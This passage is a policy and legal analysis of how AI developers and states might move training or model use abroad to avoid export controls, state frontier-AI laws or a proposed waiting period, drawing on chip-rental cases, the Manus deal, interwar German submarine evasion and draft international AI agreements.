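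Federal export controls would not usually stop it either. In January 2025 BIS created a control on the weights of some advanced models, but it never enforced the rule containing that control, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control. Sending software code abroad has long counted as an export. Copying weights abroad probably does too, but weights as such no longer need a licence for most destinations. Embargoes, blacklists and limits on military uses still apply. The parent could also keep the weights on a server in California and let the laboratory use the model remotely. BIS has generally taken the view that remote use of software is not an export if the foreign user cannot download the software or receive any of its code.

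The law is harder to apply if the two companies split the training. Suppose the parent uses 9 × 10^25 operations in California and the subsidiary adds 2 × 10^25 abroad. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total, so the result, at 1.1 × 10^26, is a frontier model. But it might have no frontier developer, because the definition of that term refers to the computing power that "the person has used" and neither company used 10^26 operations itself. A court could avoid this by treating the parent as having "initiated" the whole project or by counting the parent's computation towards the subsidiary's total. New York and Illinois could treat the two companies as a group acting in concert, provided their laws applied to the model.

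If the parent were Chinese instead of Californian, the rules on chips would change most. Suppliers would need a licence to sell advanced chips to the laboratory in any country, or to supply them for a data centre that will rent it enough computing power. Using Chinese-made chips may not avoid American restrictions. BIS warned in May 2025 that advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, had probably been made in breach of American rules, so companies using them anywhere could face penalties.

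The parent also has to consider China's technology controls before sending listed methods from Shanghai to the laboratory. American investors face limits too, because the Treasury treats a company at least half owned by Chinese firms as Chinese, wherever it is registered. The state safety laws become harder to apply because the laboratory no longer has a Californian parent, which was the best reason for applying SB 53.

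### Where training compute matters

Several of these results depend on the amount of computation, and the thresholds differ by a factor of up to a thousand.

| Rule | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 operations | The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model that can generate text, speech or images as general-purpose |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | The act presumes systemic risk and adds safety duties |
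| US outbound investment | 10^23 operations | An American investor in a Chinese developer must notify Treasury |
| US outbound investment | 10^25 operations, or 10^24 using mainly biological sequence data | The investment is forbidden |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | The model is a frontier model |

The state laws have the highest threshold, and leading developers can now stay below it. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If its figures count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the statutes do, those models are not frontier models under any of the three state laws, wherever Anthropic trained them. A subsidiary could therefore train a leading model without raising the difficult questions about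 "initiated" or "affiliates". SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents with models below the threshold. The same model could easily exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The new American rule on data centres measures computing capacity instead of the operations used to train one model. Its limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so about 760 reach the limit. At 40 percent of peak speed, these would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations and ten years to perform 10^26. BIS can therefore restrict a Chinese-owned laboratory with far too few computers to train what the states define as a frontier model in any useful time.

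California may change its definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update them. The department must consider whether people outside a company could verify that a model is covered. A threshold based on training compute is hard for outsiders to verify when the computers are in another country.

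## AI companies working abroad under national restrictions, 2022–2026

The AI developers known to have moved work abroad because of national restrictions were responding to trade and investment controls. Chinese developers trained models in Southeast Asia, where they could rent American chips they could not buy at home, and the start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore after taking American investment. American developers have laboratories and data centres abroad, mostly for ordinary business reasons. There is no public evidence that any AI developer has moved work abroad to escape a safety law.

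| Case | What went abroad | Restriction at issue | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia | Model training on rented chips | US chip controls | Widely considered lawful before November 2026 |
| Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries | Chips they bought | US licence rule based on headquarters | Probably a breach if unlicensed |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Nvidia chips, allegedly sent on to China | US chip controls | Alleged breach, under investigation |
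| Manus | Headquarters and some staff | US investment rules, then a Chinese security order | China had its sale to Meta reversed |
| American laboratories in Europe | Research staff | None | Ordinary siting |
| American data centres in the Gulf | Chips and copies of models | US chip controls | Lawful with export licences |

### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

The American controls of October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in another country. An engineer could stay in Beijing, send code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there and copy the finished weights back.

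By 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training AI models abroad to use Nvidia chips, according to two people with direct knowledge quoted in The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times report. Training abroad had grown steadily since April of that year, when the United States restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia made only for China. The companies typically leased capacity in data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. One operator in Singapore called the practice "all legally compliant". Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

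Some work stayed in China. Chinese companies may not move private data out of the country, so they had to customise models for Chinese clients at home. They also increasingly used Chinese chips to run finished models. DeepSeek, another leading developer, reportedly trained its models in China on Nvidia chips it had bought before the American bans. Part of the rented capacity abroad served foreign customers, so its size is not a measure of how much training moved abroad to avoid the controls.

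The largest plan to become public was ByteDance's. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia (summarised in The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*). Investors, including a Singapore venture capital firm, had set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani had been leasing older Nvidia chips to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025.

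Aolani said that it followed all export rules and that its customers did not own the chips. Nvidia said the rules were designed to let cloud companies operate outside restricted countries such as China. The United States already required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but Aolani was not one.

ByteDance also had business reasons to want computers abroad. It earned about a quarter of its revenue outside China and had large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. It reportedly planned to use the Malaysian chips for research outside China and its foreign customers.

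The planned chips would have cost over $2.5 billion, while Aolani said it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware, according to the Reuters story *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*, published in The Standard. Reuters could not verify the plan, and it is unclear how many of the chips Aolani later installed.

Demand for data centres gave Malaysia a new industry, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026. Neither figure separates projects for Chinese customers from those for American and other companies, so Malaysia's gain from the chip controls was smaller than these totals,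 perhaps much smaller.

### Buying chips through foreign subsidiaries

Some Chinese firms bought chips through their own subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole*, which drew on a South China Morning Post report. One unnamed source put the total in the hundreds of thousands, but the article's headline refers to chips and its text to servers, which usually contain several chips each. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how much the subsidiaries bought.

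Sources also disagree on whether the purchases were legal. Tom's Hardware described them as legal and wrote that the United States had closed a loophole on 31 May 2026. But BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued that day, dates the licence requirement for such subsidiaries to 17 November 2023. If BIS is right, a subsidiary that bought advanced chips without a licence after that date was part of a breach.

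The agency had caused some of the confusion itself. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the previous administration had issued in January. Parts of that rule had restated older requirements, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure whether those parts still applied. The guidance answered questions on this point, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. A company could have honestly believed in late 2025 that it needed no licence, though that belief would not have made the purchase lawful.

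Trade lawyers quoted by Liu (2026) in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* also saw the guidance as clarifying existing law. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the chip supply chain. The guidance did not require data centres that had received unlicensed chips to stop using them, at least until BIS gave further notice.

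### Alleged smuggling into China

Shipping restricted chips from Southeast Asia into China without a licence is a much clearer breach. The best-documented allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and the Singapore authorities inspected Megaspeed's sites together. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated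 possible false declarations about servers exported to Malaysia. In November 2026, the American departments still said only that criminal conduct "may have occurred".

The case drew wide attention that month, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the United States could legally have acted against Megaspeed but hesitated for diplomatic reasons.

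The news site The Information reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was training models on thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips, which had first gone to data centres in Southeast Asia. The report rests on anonymous sources, and Nvidia said at the time that it had seen nothing to substantiate it, though The Decoder treats it as proof that American fears were justified. The allegation does not necessarily contradict the account that DeepSeek trained on chips bought before the bans, since the company could have used both, and in either case it did its training in China.

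The host governments acted against smuggling, but the rental business continued. Singapore arrested nine people in a related case. In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to track every shipment of advanced Nvidia chips, and in July Malaysia began requiring a permit to move them out of the country. These measures did not stop a Chinese company from using chips that stayed in Malaysia.

### The American rule on remote access

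Congress tried first to restrict renting. In 2025, Michael Lawler, a New York congressman, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, according to a Korean news report, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026).

BIS then restricted renting through its rule of 19 November 2026, without waiting for the bill to become law. ByteDance's Malaysian plan far exceeds the rule's limit on computing power for Chinese-headquartered groups. Even if each of the plan's 36,000 B200s counted as only one H100, an older and slower chip, the total would be about 47 times the limit.

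A week earlier, 황 had reported that the government was considering new licence requirements for seven countries, including Norway and South Africa. The final rule left those two out and kept the other five.

The rule also puts pressure on host governments. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerated evasion, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible penalties. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply. He had good reason to avoid a dispute because Malaysia's data centres depended on American chips. But compliance also put some investment at risk. Mustaffa reported that investors and lenders were reassessing projects that relied on Chinese demand.

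It is too early to know how many Chinese customers will leave. Existing suppliers still have until February to obtain licences, and some may get them. The rule has also created doubt about past rentals. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese users are "significant but contestable". The companies had a strong argument at the time that the rentals were legal, because BIS's earlier opinions had left remote computing outside its rules.

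### Manus

Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, moved its headquarters instead of its computing. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports with little supervision. The company was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It launched Manus in March 2025.

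In May 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect. The company then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and re-incorporated in Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes this as a way around the American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms. The move came after Benchmark's investment, so it cannot explain how Benchmark was able to invest, but it would have made later American funding, or a sale to an American company, much easier.

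Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. The Chinese authorities opened an inquiry soon after Meta announced the deal. By early May 2026 China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

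Meta nevertheless obeyed the order. From the start of June it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026) reported that Meta had ended all operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by 12 June.

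On 11 August Manus told its users that it would become independent again. It also said it would delete data that some of them had generated since the purchase, to comply with "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". It did not name the requirements or the countries.

The three founders had taken back control of Manus by 1 September, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026). Its long-term ownership was still unclear. One option under discussion would make Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, the biggest shareholder, which would bring Manus back under Chinese influence while its headquarters stayed in Singapore.

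The case shows that a company does not necessarily escape its old home state's control by registering in another country. It is unclear how China enforced its order on an American buyer and a Singapore company. China could have claimed authority over technology developed in Beijing and Wuhan, or over the founders as Chinese citizens. Meta also had a commercial reason to comply, because Chinese companies advertising to customers abroad provided about a tenth of its revenue in 2024. Neither side has explained which of these mattered most.

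Singapore gained the head office of a well-known AI company and kept it after the split. None of this stayed hidden for long, because the company openly presented itself as a Singapore business and Meta announced the purchase.

### American laboratories and data centres abroad

Google DeepMind in London is the best-known foreign laboratory of an American AI company. Its founders started DeepMind there in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, long before any government had a law on frontier AI. It now leads development of Google's Gemini models, with staff in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic also opened offices in London, partly to hire researchers. Britain gains mainly skilled jobs and a strong AI research community.

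A research office does not need its own copy of a model's weights, because its staff can work on computers in another country. In its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, Google said it had trained them in several data centres but did not say where these were. The public therefore cannot tell how much of the training, if any, took place in Britain, or whether the weights are stored there.

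Data centres in the Gulf depend more directly on American permission. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published the same day, said it was "essential that we do not offshore this critical technology". In May the Trump administration abandoned the rule and backed plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

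OpenAI announced that it would be a main user of the campus through a project called Stargate UAE. The Emirati company G42 would build a one-gigawatt cluster, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle would run it. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to come online in 2026. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

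The United States had already made G42 sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, in 2024, according to The Decoder. In return, G42 kept its supply of Nvidia chips and secured a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. The American government feared that Chinese companies might use restricted chips through G42 even if the chips never reached China.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its licensed chips in the United Arab Emirates to offer its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others. A computer must load a model's weights to run it, so at least working copies of some models' weights were probably in the country. This does not show that any company trained a frontier model there. The Emirates gained computing power near their own businesses and a role in the American AI industry, while the developers gained customers, capital and electricity.

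All of these projects are public, and the companies in the Gulf asked for permission instead of avoiding the controls. Placing chips and weights abroad may still create risks, such as theft or pressure from the host government. Those risks are grounds for objecting to American policy, but they do not show that the companies evaded it.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic went further than American law required. Its terms already barred customers in China from using its AI model, Claude, but Chinese companies could still use it through subsidiaries registered in other countries. On 5 September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would also refuse service to any firm, wherever it operated, that was more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another country where it did not offer Claude.

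Anthropic gave national security reasons. It said the Chinese government could legally compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also said the firms could use Claude to develop competing models, including by training them on Claude's answers. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

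A company can apply a rule like this without a treaty or a new law, by refusing customers. How well the rule works depends on how well the company can find out who owns them. A firm could hide its Chinese parent by using a nominee shareholder or buying access through someone else's account.

Manus would be a difficult case. One of its founders said in March 2025 that it ran partly on Claude. If Tencent became its largest shareholder with less than half of the shares, Manus would stay below the 50 percent threshold. But Anthropic's announcement also covered ownership that gave control to someone in an unsupported country, so Anthropic might still refuse to serve Manus.

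### Safety laws and relocation

Developers have had little time to relocate to avoid safety laws. California's law is less than a year old, and those of New York and Illinois have not taken effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but a developer gains little by training outside the EU if it still wants to sell there.

The clearest threat to leave a jurisdiction came in May 2023, before any of these laws existed, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In July 2024 Meta decided not to release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable. Meta's main dispute there was over personal data, not catastrophic risks, and it withheld a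 product but did not move a laboratory.

A company could have moved a training run abroad to avoid legal restrictions without outsiders noticing. The public learned of Alibaba's and ByteDance's training in Southeast Asia mainly because insiders spoke to journalists, and those companies had to rent large data centres from other firms. Fewer outsiders would know if an American developer gave a run to its own foreign laboratory, and the developer could explain the choice by pointing to cheaper electricity or available staff. But present laws give it little reason to do so, because they mainly require plans, reports and audits, which cost much less than moving a large research team, and none of them bans training a powerful model.

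## How far the interwar cases apply to AI developers

If governments begin to forbid some kinds of AI work, instead of mainly asking for plans and reports, developers will have more reason to move that work abroad. The interwar cases are only a partial guide to what would happen then, because the German government usually wanted the firms to succeed.

### State evasion and company evasion

In state evasion, a government uses companies to escape a limit it has accepted. Germany did this from 1925 at the latest, when its navy put money into IvS and took shares in it through a front company. In company evasion, a company escapes rules that its own government wants to enforce. None of the main interwar cases is a clear example of this. Krupp's hidden shares in Bofors come closest, but there Krupp probably evaded Swedish law rather than German law.

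The distinction determines whether the home state will enforce a rule. A law that made German shipyards responsible for their Dutch subsidiary would have achieved little in 1925, because the government that would have enforced it was also paying the subsidiary. The same law could work well against a company acting without government support.

No AI arrangement is yet a case of state evasion, because no treaty caps the training of AI models. A case could arise if the United States and China agreed on a cap and one of them quietly paid a company to exceed it in a third country. The Chinese developers that rented American chips in Malaysia were more like customers getting round an embargo, because China never agreed to the American export controls. It would be company evasion if an American developer assigned a training run to its foreign laboratory to avoid an American safety law.

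Captain Lohmann hid the navy's secret projects from parliament and some of them from his own superiors, so one part of the German state was deceiving another. A defence ministry with a secret AI project abroad might likewise hide it from other parts of the state. A court or parliament could still enforce a limit that the ministry wanted to ignore, but only if someone told it about the project.

### Designers, weights and research staff

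The German Navy's main difficulty was keeping up the skills of about ten experienced designers. Old drawings could not replace them, as the navy found when it had to pay IvS to design a wartime submarine a second time.

An AI developer can move much of what it has achieved by copying a file. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send to another country in about a quarter of an hour. The copy works as well as the original, and its abilities aren't lost through retirement as an engineer's are. This makes evasion much easier if the aim is to use an existing model in a forbidden way.

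Building the next model still takes people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. The paper comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt such development. It also cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. These figures are for the whole industry, so one company's core group might be only a few dozen people, not much larger than IvS. A company that already has a laboratory abroad would not need to move anyone.

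The difference between weights and staff is also shrinking, because models now do part of the research. Unlike a submarine drawing, a copy of a capable model includes some of the research staff's skill.

Governments can give specialists a reason to stay in permitted work, which the Treaty of Versailles did not do for German submarine designers. Scher and colleagues give the example of the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

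### What outsiders could see

Anyone in Cádiz could see a submarine on the slipway, but the drawing office in The Hague looked like any other office. Some AI work is similarly easier to see than the rest. Training a frontier model takes a large building and a lot of electricity, while using a finished model for research can take far less of both.

Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 chips, or the equivalent, is hard to hide. Each chip draws about 700 watts, so the chips alone would use about 70 megawatts, and satellites can see the power lines and waste heat. They think intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. These estimates are informed judgements that have not been tested.

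Under optimistic assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 117 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold American state laws use to define a frontier model. About 3,200 chips could do it in a year. A developer willing to wait could therefore train such a model at a site small enough that intelligence services might miss it, but the developer would fall behind competitors in the meantime.

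Better training methods will make such sites harder to find. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years.

Finding a data centre also does not reveal who is using it. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in other firms' data centres in Southeast Asia, and the public learned of it mainly from insiders. The location of the chips is uncertain too. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s were smuggled into China, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody was tracking them well.

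A large training run is harder to hide than the submarine design office IvS was, unless the developer rents space in a data center with other customers. Research done with an existing model is at least as easy to hide as submarine design was.

### Time, money and host countries

CV 707, the prototype built in Finland, took about four years from the first design work to its trials, and Germany then had to build a fleet, so the Allies had years to notice and object. A foreign laboratory that already has chips can use a copied model on the day it arrives. Investigators may need much longer. After about two years of investigating Megaspeed for suspected chip smuggling, American officials still said only that crimes might have occurred. At that pace, a government could punish a company for using a model too early but could not stop it in time.

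Cost makes evasion harder for anyone who has to buy the computers. The German Navy paid about $240,000 towards the Turkish submarines, or a few million in today's dollars, whereas 10,000 H100s would cost over $300 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. A purchase of that size involves lenders, landlords and suppliers, any of whom may reveal it. But a company that already owns the chips pays almost nothing extra to run a copied model on them, so it doesn't need a secret fund like Lohmann's, which a journalist discovered.

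Host countries want much the same things as they did between the wars. The Netherlands and Finland gained shipyard work and submarines, while Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates gain investment and computing power. But today's hosts depend on chips that the United States can withhold, and the Allies had no comparable hold over Dutch or Finnish shipyards. Malaysia told its data centres to comply with the American rule on remote access before the rule took effect.

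The United States' ability to cut off chips makes evasion harder for companies it wants to stop. It would not help if the American government were evading an agreement, because the government would be unlikely to cut off chips to its own project. This ability may also weaken as China builds its own chip industry.

### Testing a waiting period

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a restraint specific enough to test these points. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for an American law on frontier AI, including a speed limit on using AI to improve its successors. Nobody could use a significantly more capable new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, though an agency could later lengthen the wait. The quoted wording appears in *Reacting to Dario's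 "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The sentence describes a forbidden use but does not specify whom the ban binds or where it applies. Suppose it became law, and a California developer finished a new model and immediately copied the weights to a laboratory it owned in Singapore, where engineers used the model to devise training methods for its successor and sent the results back. Congress would have to state expressly that the law covers such use abroad, because American courts presume that federal and state statutes apply only within the jurisdiction that enacted them.

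The table shows which kinds of clause would cover use of the model during the wait. The chip-based clause would apply to any chip made with American technology, wherever it is and whoever owns it.

| Who uses the model | Territorial | Nationality | Ownership | Chip-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean staff of the laboratory, in Singapore | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An American employee of the laboratory, in Singapore | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
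| The parent's engineer in California, on the laboratory's computers | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An independent Singapore firm with a licence from the developer | No | No | No | Yes |

A territorial clause would leave the same gap as the Versailles ban on building submarines "in Germany". It probably wouldn't stop the developer from bringing the results home, because it would restrict use of the model, not of ideas that came from it. A nationality clause would cover the laboratory's American employees, but the company could give the work to colleagues of other nationalities.

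An ownership clause would close this gap by making the parent responsible for every company it controls. American rules on investment in Chinese technology already impose such a duty on parents. But the clause would not cover an independent foreign firm, and a developer could give the weights to one in return for its research, much as Krupp exchanged designs and steel for access to Bofors without owning a majority of its shares.

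The chip-based clause covers the most cases but would be the hardest to enforce. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that computing hardware report how much computation it performs to a national agency and eventually to an international one as well. Such reports could expose an undeclared training run. But the waiting period restricts what people do with a finished model, and the laboratory's computers might perform the same amount of computation for customers as for research. Scher and colleagues also think that checking for new training is much easier than checking what an existing model is doing.

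Amodei also supports three chip bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Chip Security bill, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. That would help against smuggling, but knowing that a chip is in Singapore doesn't show which model it runs. The United States could instead make chip exports conditional on the buyer keeping records of its AI research and opening them to auditors.

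A more direct remedy would be to regulate the copying. The law could forbid a developer to give a new model's weights, or unrestricted access to them, to anyone who had not accepted the same waiting period. The forbidden act would take place in California, where American courts have clear authority, and the ban would cover the independent firm as well as the subsidiary. The ban would not cover a model that the subsidiary trained entirely abroad, so the law would still need an ownership clause.

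A company can also bind its own laboratories without any law. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will observe a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it over time. Häggström, who considers 14 days hopelessly short, quotes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). It begins "we will not apply that model". "We" presumably includes Anthropic's foreign offices, though the company could remove any doubt by naming its subsidiaries.

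Whether evading the wait would be worth the trouble depends partly on how much the wait would slow developers. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a general wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months. The delay is no longer than that because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

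Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they do not confirm each other, and both assume that everyone obeys. If they are roughly right, a company that ignored every wait might gain a lead of a few months over one that complied, which could be enough to tempt a company in a close race. That lead is much shorter than the year and a half that IvS may have saved the German Navy, but the AI company would only have to copy a file to get it.

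### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with work abroad more directly than the Treaty of Versailles did. Article VII requires each member state to ban people and companies from doing what the convention forbids the state to do, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. The state must also apply those penalties to its nationals anywhere in the world, though this duty covers only "natural persons" (human beings), according to the *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) by the OPCW, which administers the convention.

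A similar article on submarines would have obliged Germany to make Hans Techel's design work in The Hague a crime. It would not have obliged Germany to punish IvS, a Dutch company, though the Netherlands would have had to do so if it had joined the treaty. The convention also forbids helping anyone break its rules, and under a similar ban, a shipyard in Kiel could not lawfully have paid for the work. The convention thus closes most of the gap without an ownership rule, but only because nearly every country has joined it.

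National laws have been slow to follow. In an early review, the OPCW found that only 18 of the national laws it had examined applied to nationals abroad. By July 2025, 132 of the 193 member states reported full coverage, up from 122 in 2013, and nine more reported partial coverage. The other 52 had reported neither, almost three decades after the convention took effect. These figures are self-reported and do not measure prosecutions.

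Such delays would matter more for AI. Making chemical weapons requires materials and equipment, but a developer could send model weights within minutes to any country with suitable computers. An AI treaty could reduce the problem by making the duty abroad cover companies and any subsidiaries they control. Even that would do little to stop evasion by states, because a government in Germany's position in 1925 would have had to prosecute the designers it was paying.

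### Draft AI agreements

An American waiting period would not bind Chinese developers. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China, but he opposes a pause and would keep the export controls.

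Several authors have drafted international agreements to limit AI training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A more detailed draft by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and that limit would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and an international technical body could monitor them. Such an agreement would hardly need a waiting period, since companies could not lawfully train much stronger models.

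The draft requires each government to stop any "entity within its jurisdiction" from breaking the limits, but it does not expressly mention nationals or subsidiaries abroad. A government could read "jurisdiction" to include its citizens abroad, since international law generally lets states regulate their own nationals. It could also read the word to mean only its territory, as Germany surely would have done. Negotiators could avoid this dispute by naming nationals and controlled companies in the text.

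Another article fits the IvS arrangement more closely. It forbids governments to assist prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising or teaching it. Scher and colleagues wrote it for work divided among countries, such as when a company in one country hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Applied to submarine design in the 1920s, it would have covered the German Navy's payments, the advisers who went abroad and the Dutch government's permission for IvS, provided the Netherlands had signed.

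If there is credible evidence of a violation, the draft agreement's Executive Council can order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. But the council initially consists of the United States and China, and each inspection needs the consent of both, so either could block an inspection of its own secret project. The draft partly makes up for this with continuous monitoring of declared data centres, the two countries' own intelligence work, and asylum for whistleblowers.

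Countries that refused to join would face a ban on buying AI chips, and possibly sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities in those countries. In the 1920s, by contrast, the Allies do not seem to have seriously pressed the Dutch even to close an office. A threat of force might deter a host country, but it could also start a war over a mistaken report.

### Sovereignty, conflicting laws and inspection

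Governments often object when another country regulates companies on their soil. In 1982 the Reagan administration extended its ban on supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to cover the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. Britain and France told firms in their countries to fulfil their contracts, and the United States lifted the ban that November. A country that had built its economy around American-owned AI laboratories might react the same way.

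An ownership clause can reduce this friction by placing the duty on the parent company. The American government would require the California company to use its votes and its control of the weights to make the Singapore laboratory comply, rather than send officials there itself. The host may still see this as interference, since the effect on the laboratory is the same, but it would lose little by tolerating a wait of two or three months.

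Conflicting laws are a more practical problem. A ban on using a model for certain research rarely forces a company to break another country's law, because few governments would order a laboratory to do that research. Duties to report or open records are more likely to conflict with foreign rules on privacy, employment or state secrets. The law could excuse a company that another government had compelled to violate it, but a host government friendly to the company might then issue such an order at its request. Regulators could guard against this by requiring the company to stop using the model in that country until the conflict is settled.

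A broad nationality clause could also threaten ordinary research, for example by exposing an American doctoral student in Zurich to prosecution for work on efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their draft exempts specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, and lets researchers ask a technical body whether their work is allowed. These provisions only partly address the concern, because university work on general methods can serve both medicine and frontier models. The waiting period is much narrower because it would apply for a few weeks or months to a small number of new models, and few academics would have early access to these.

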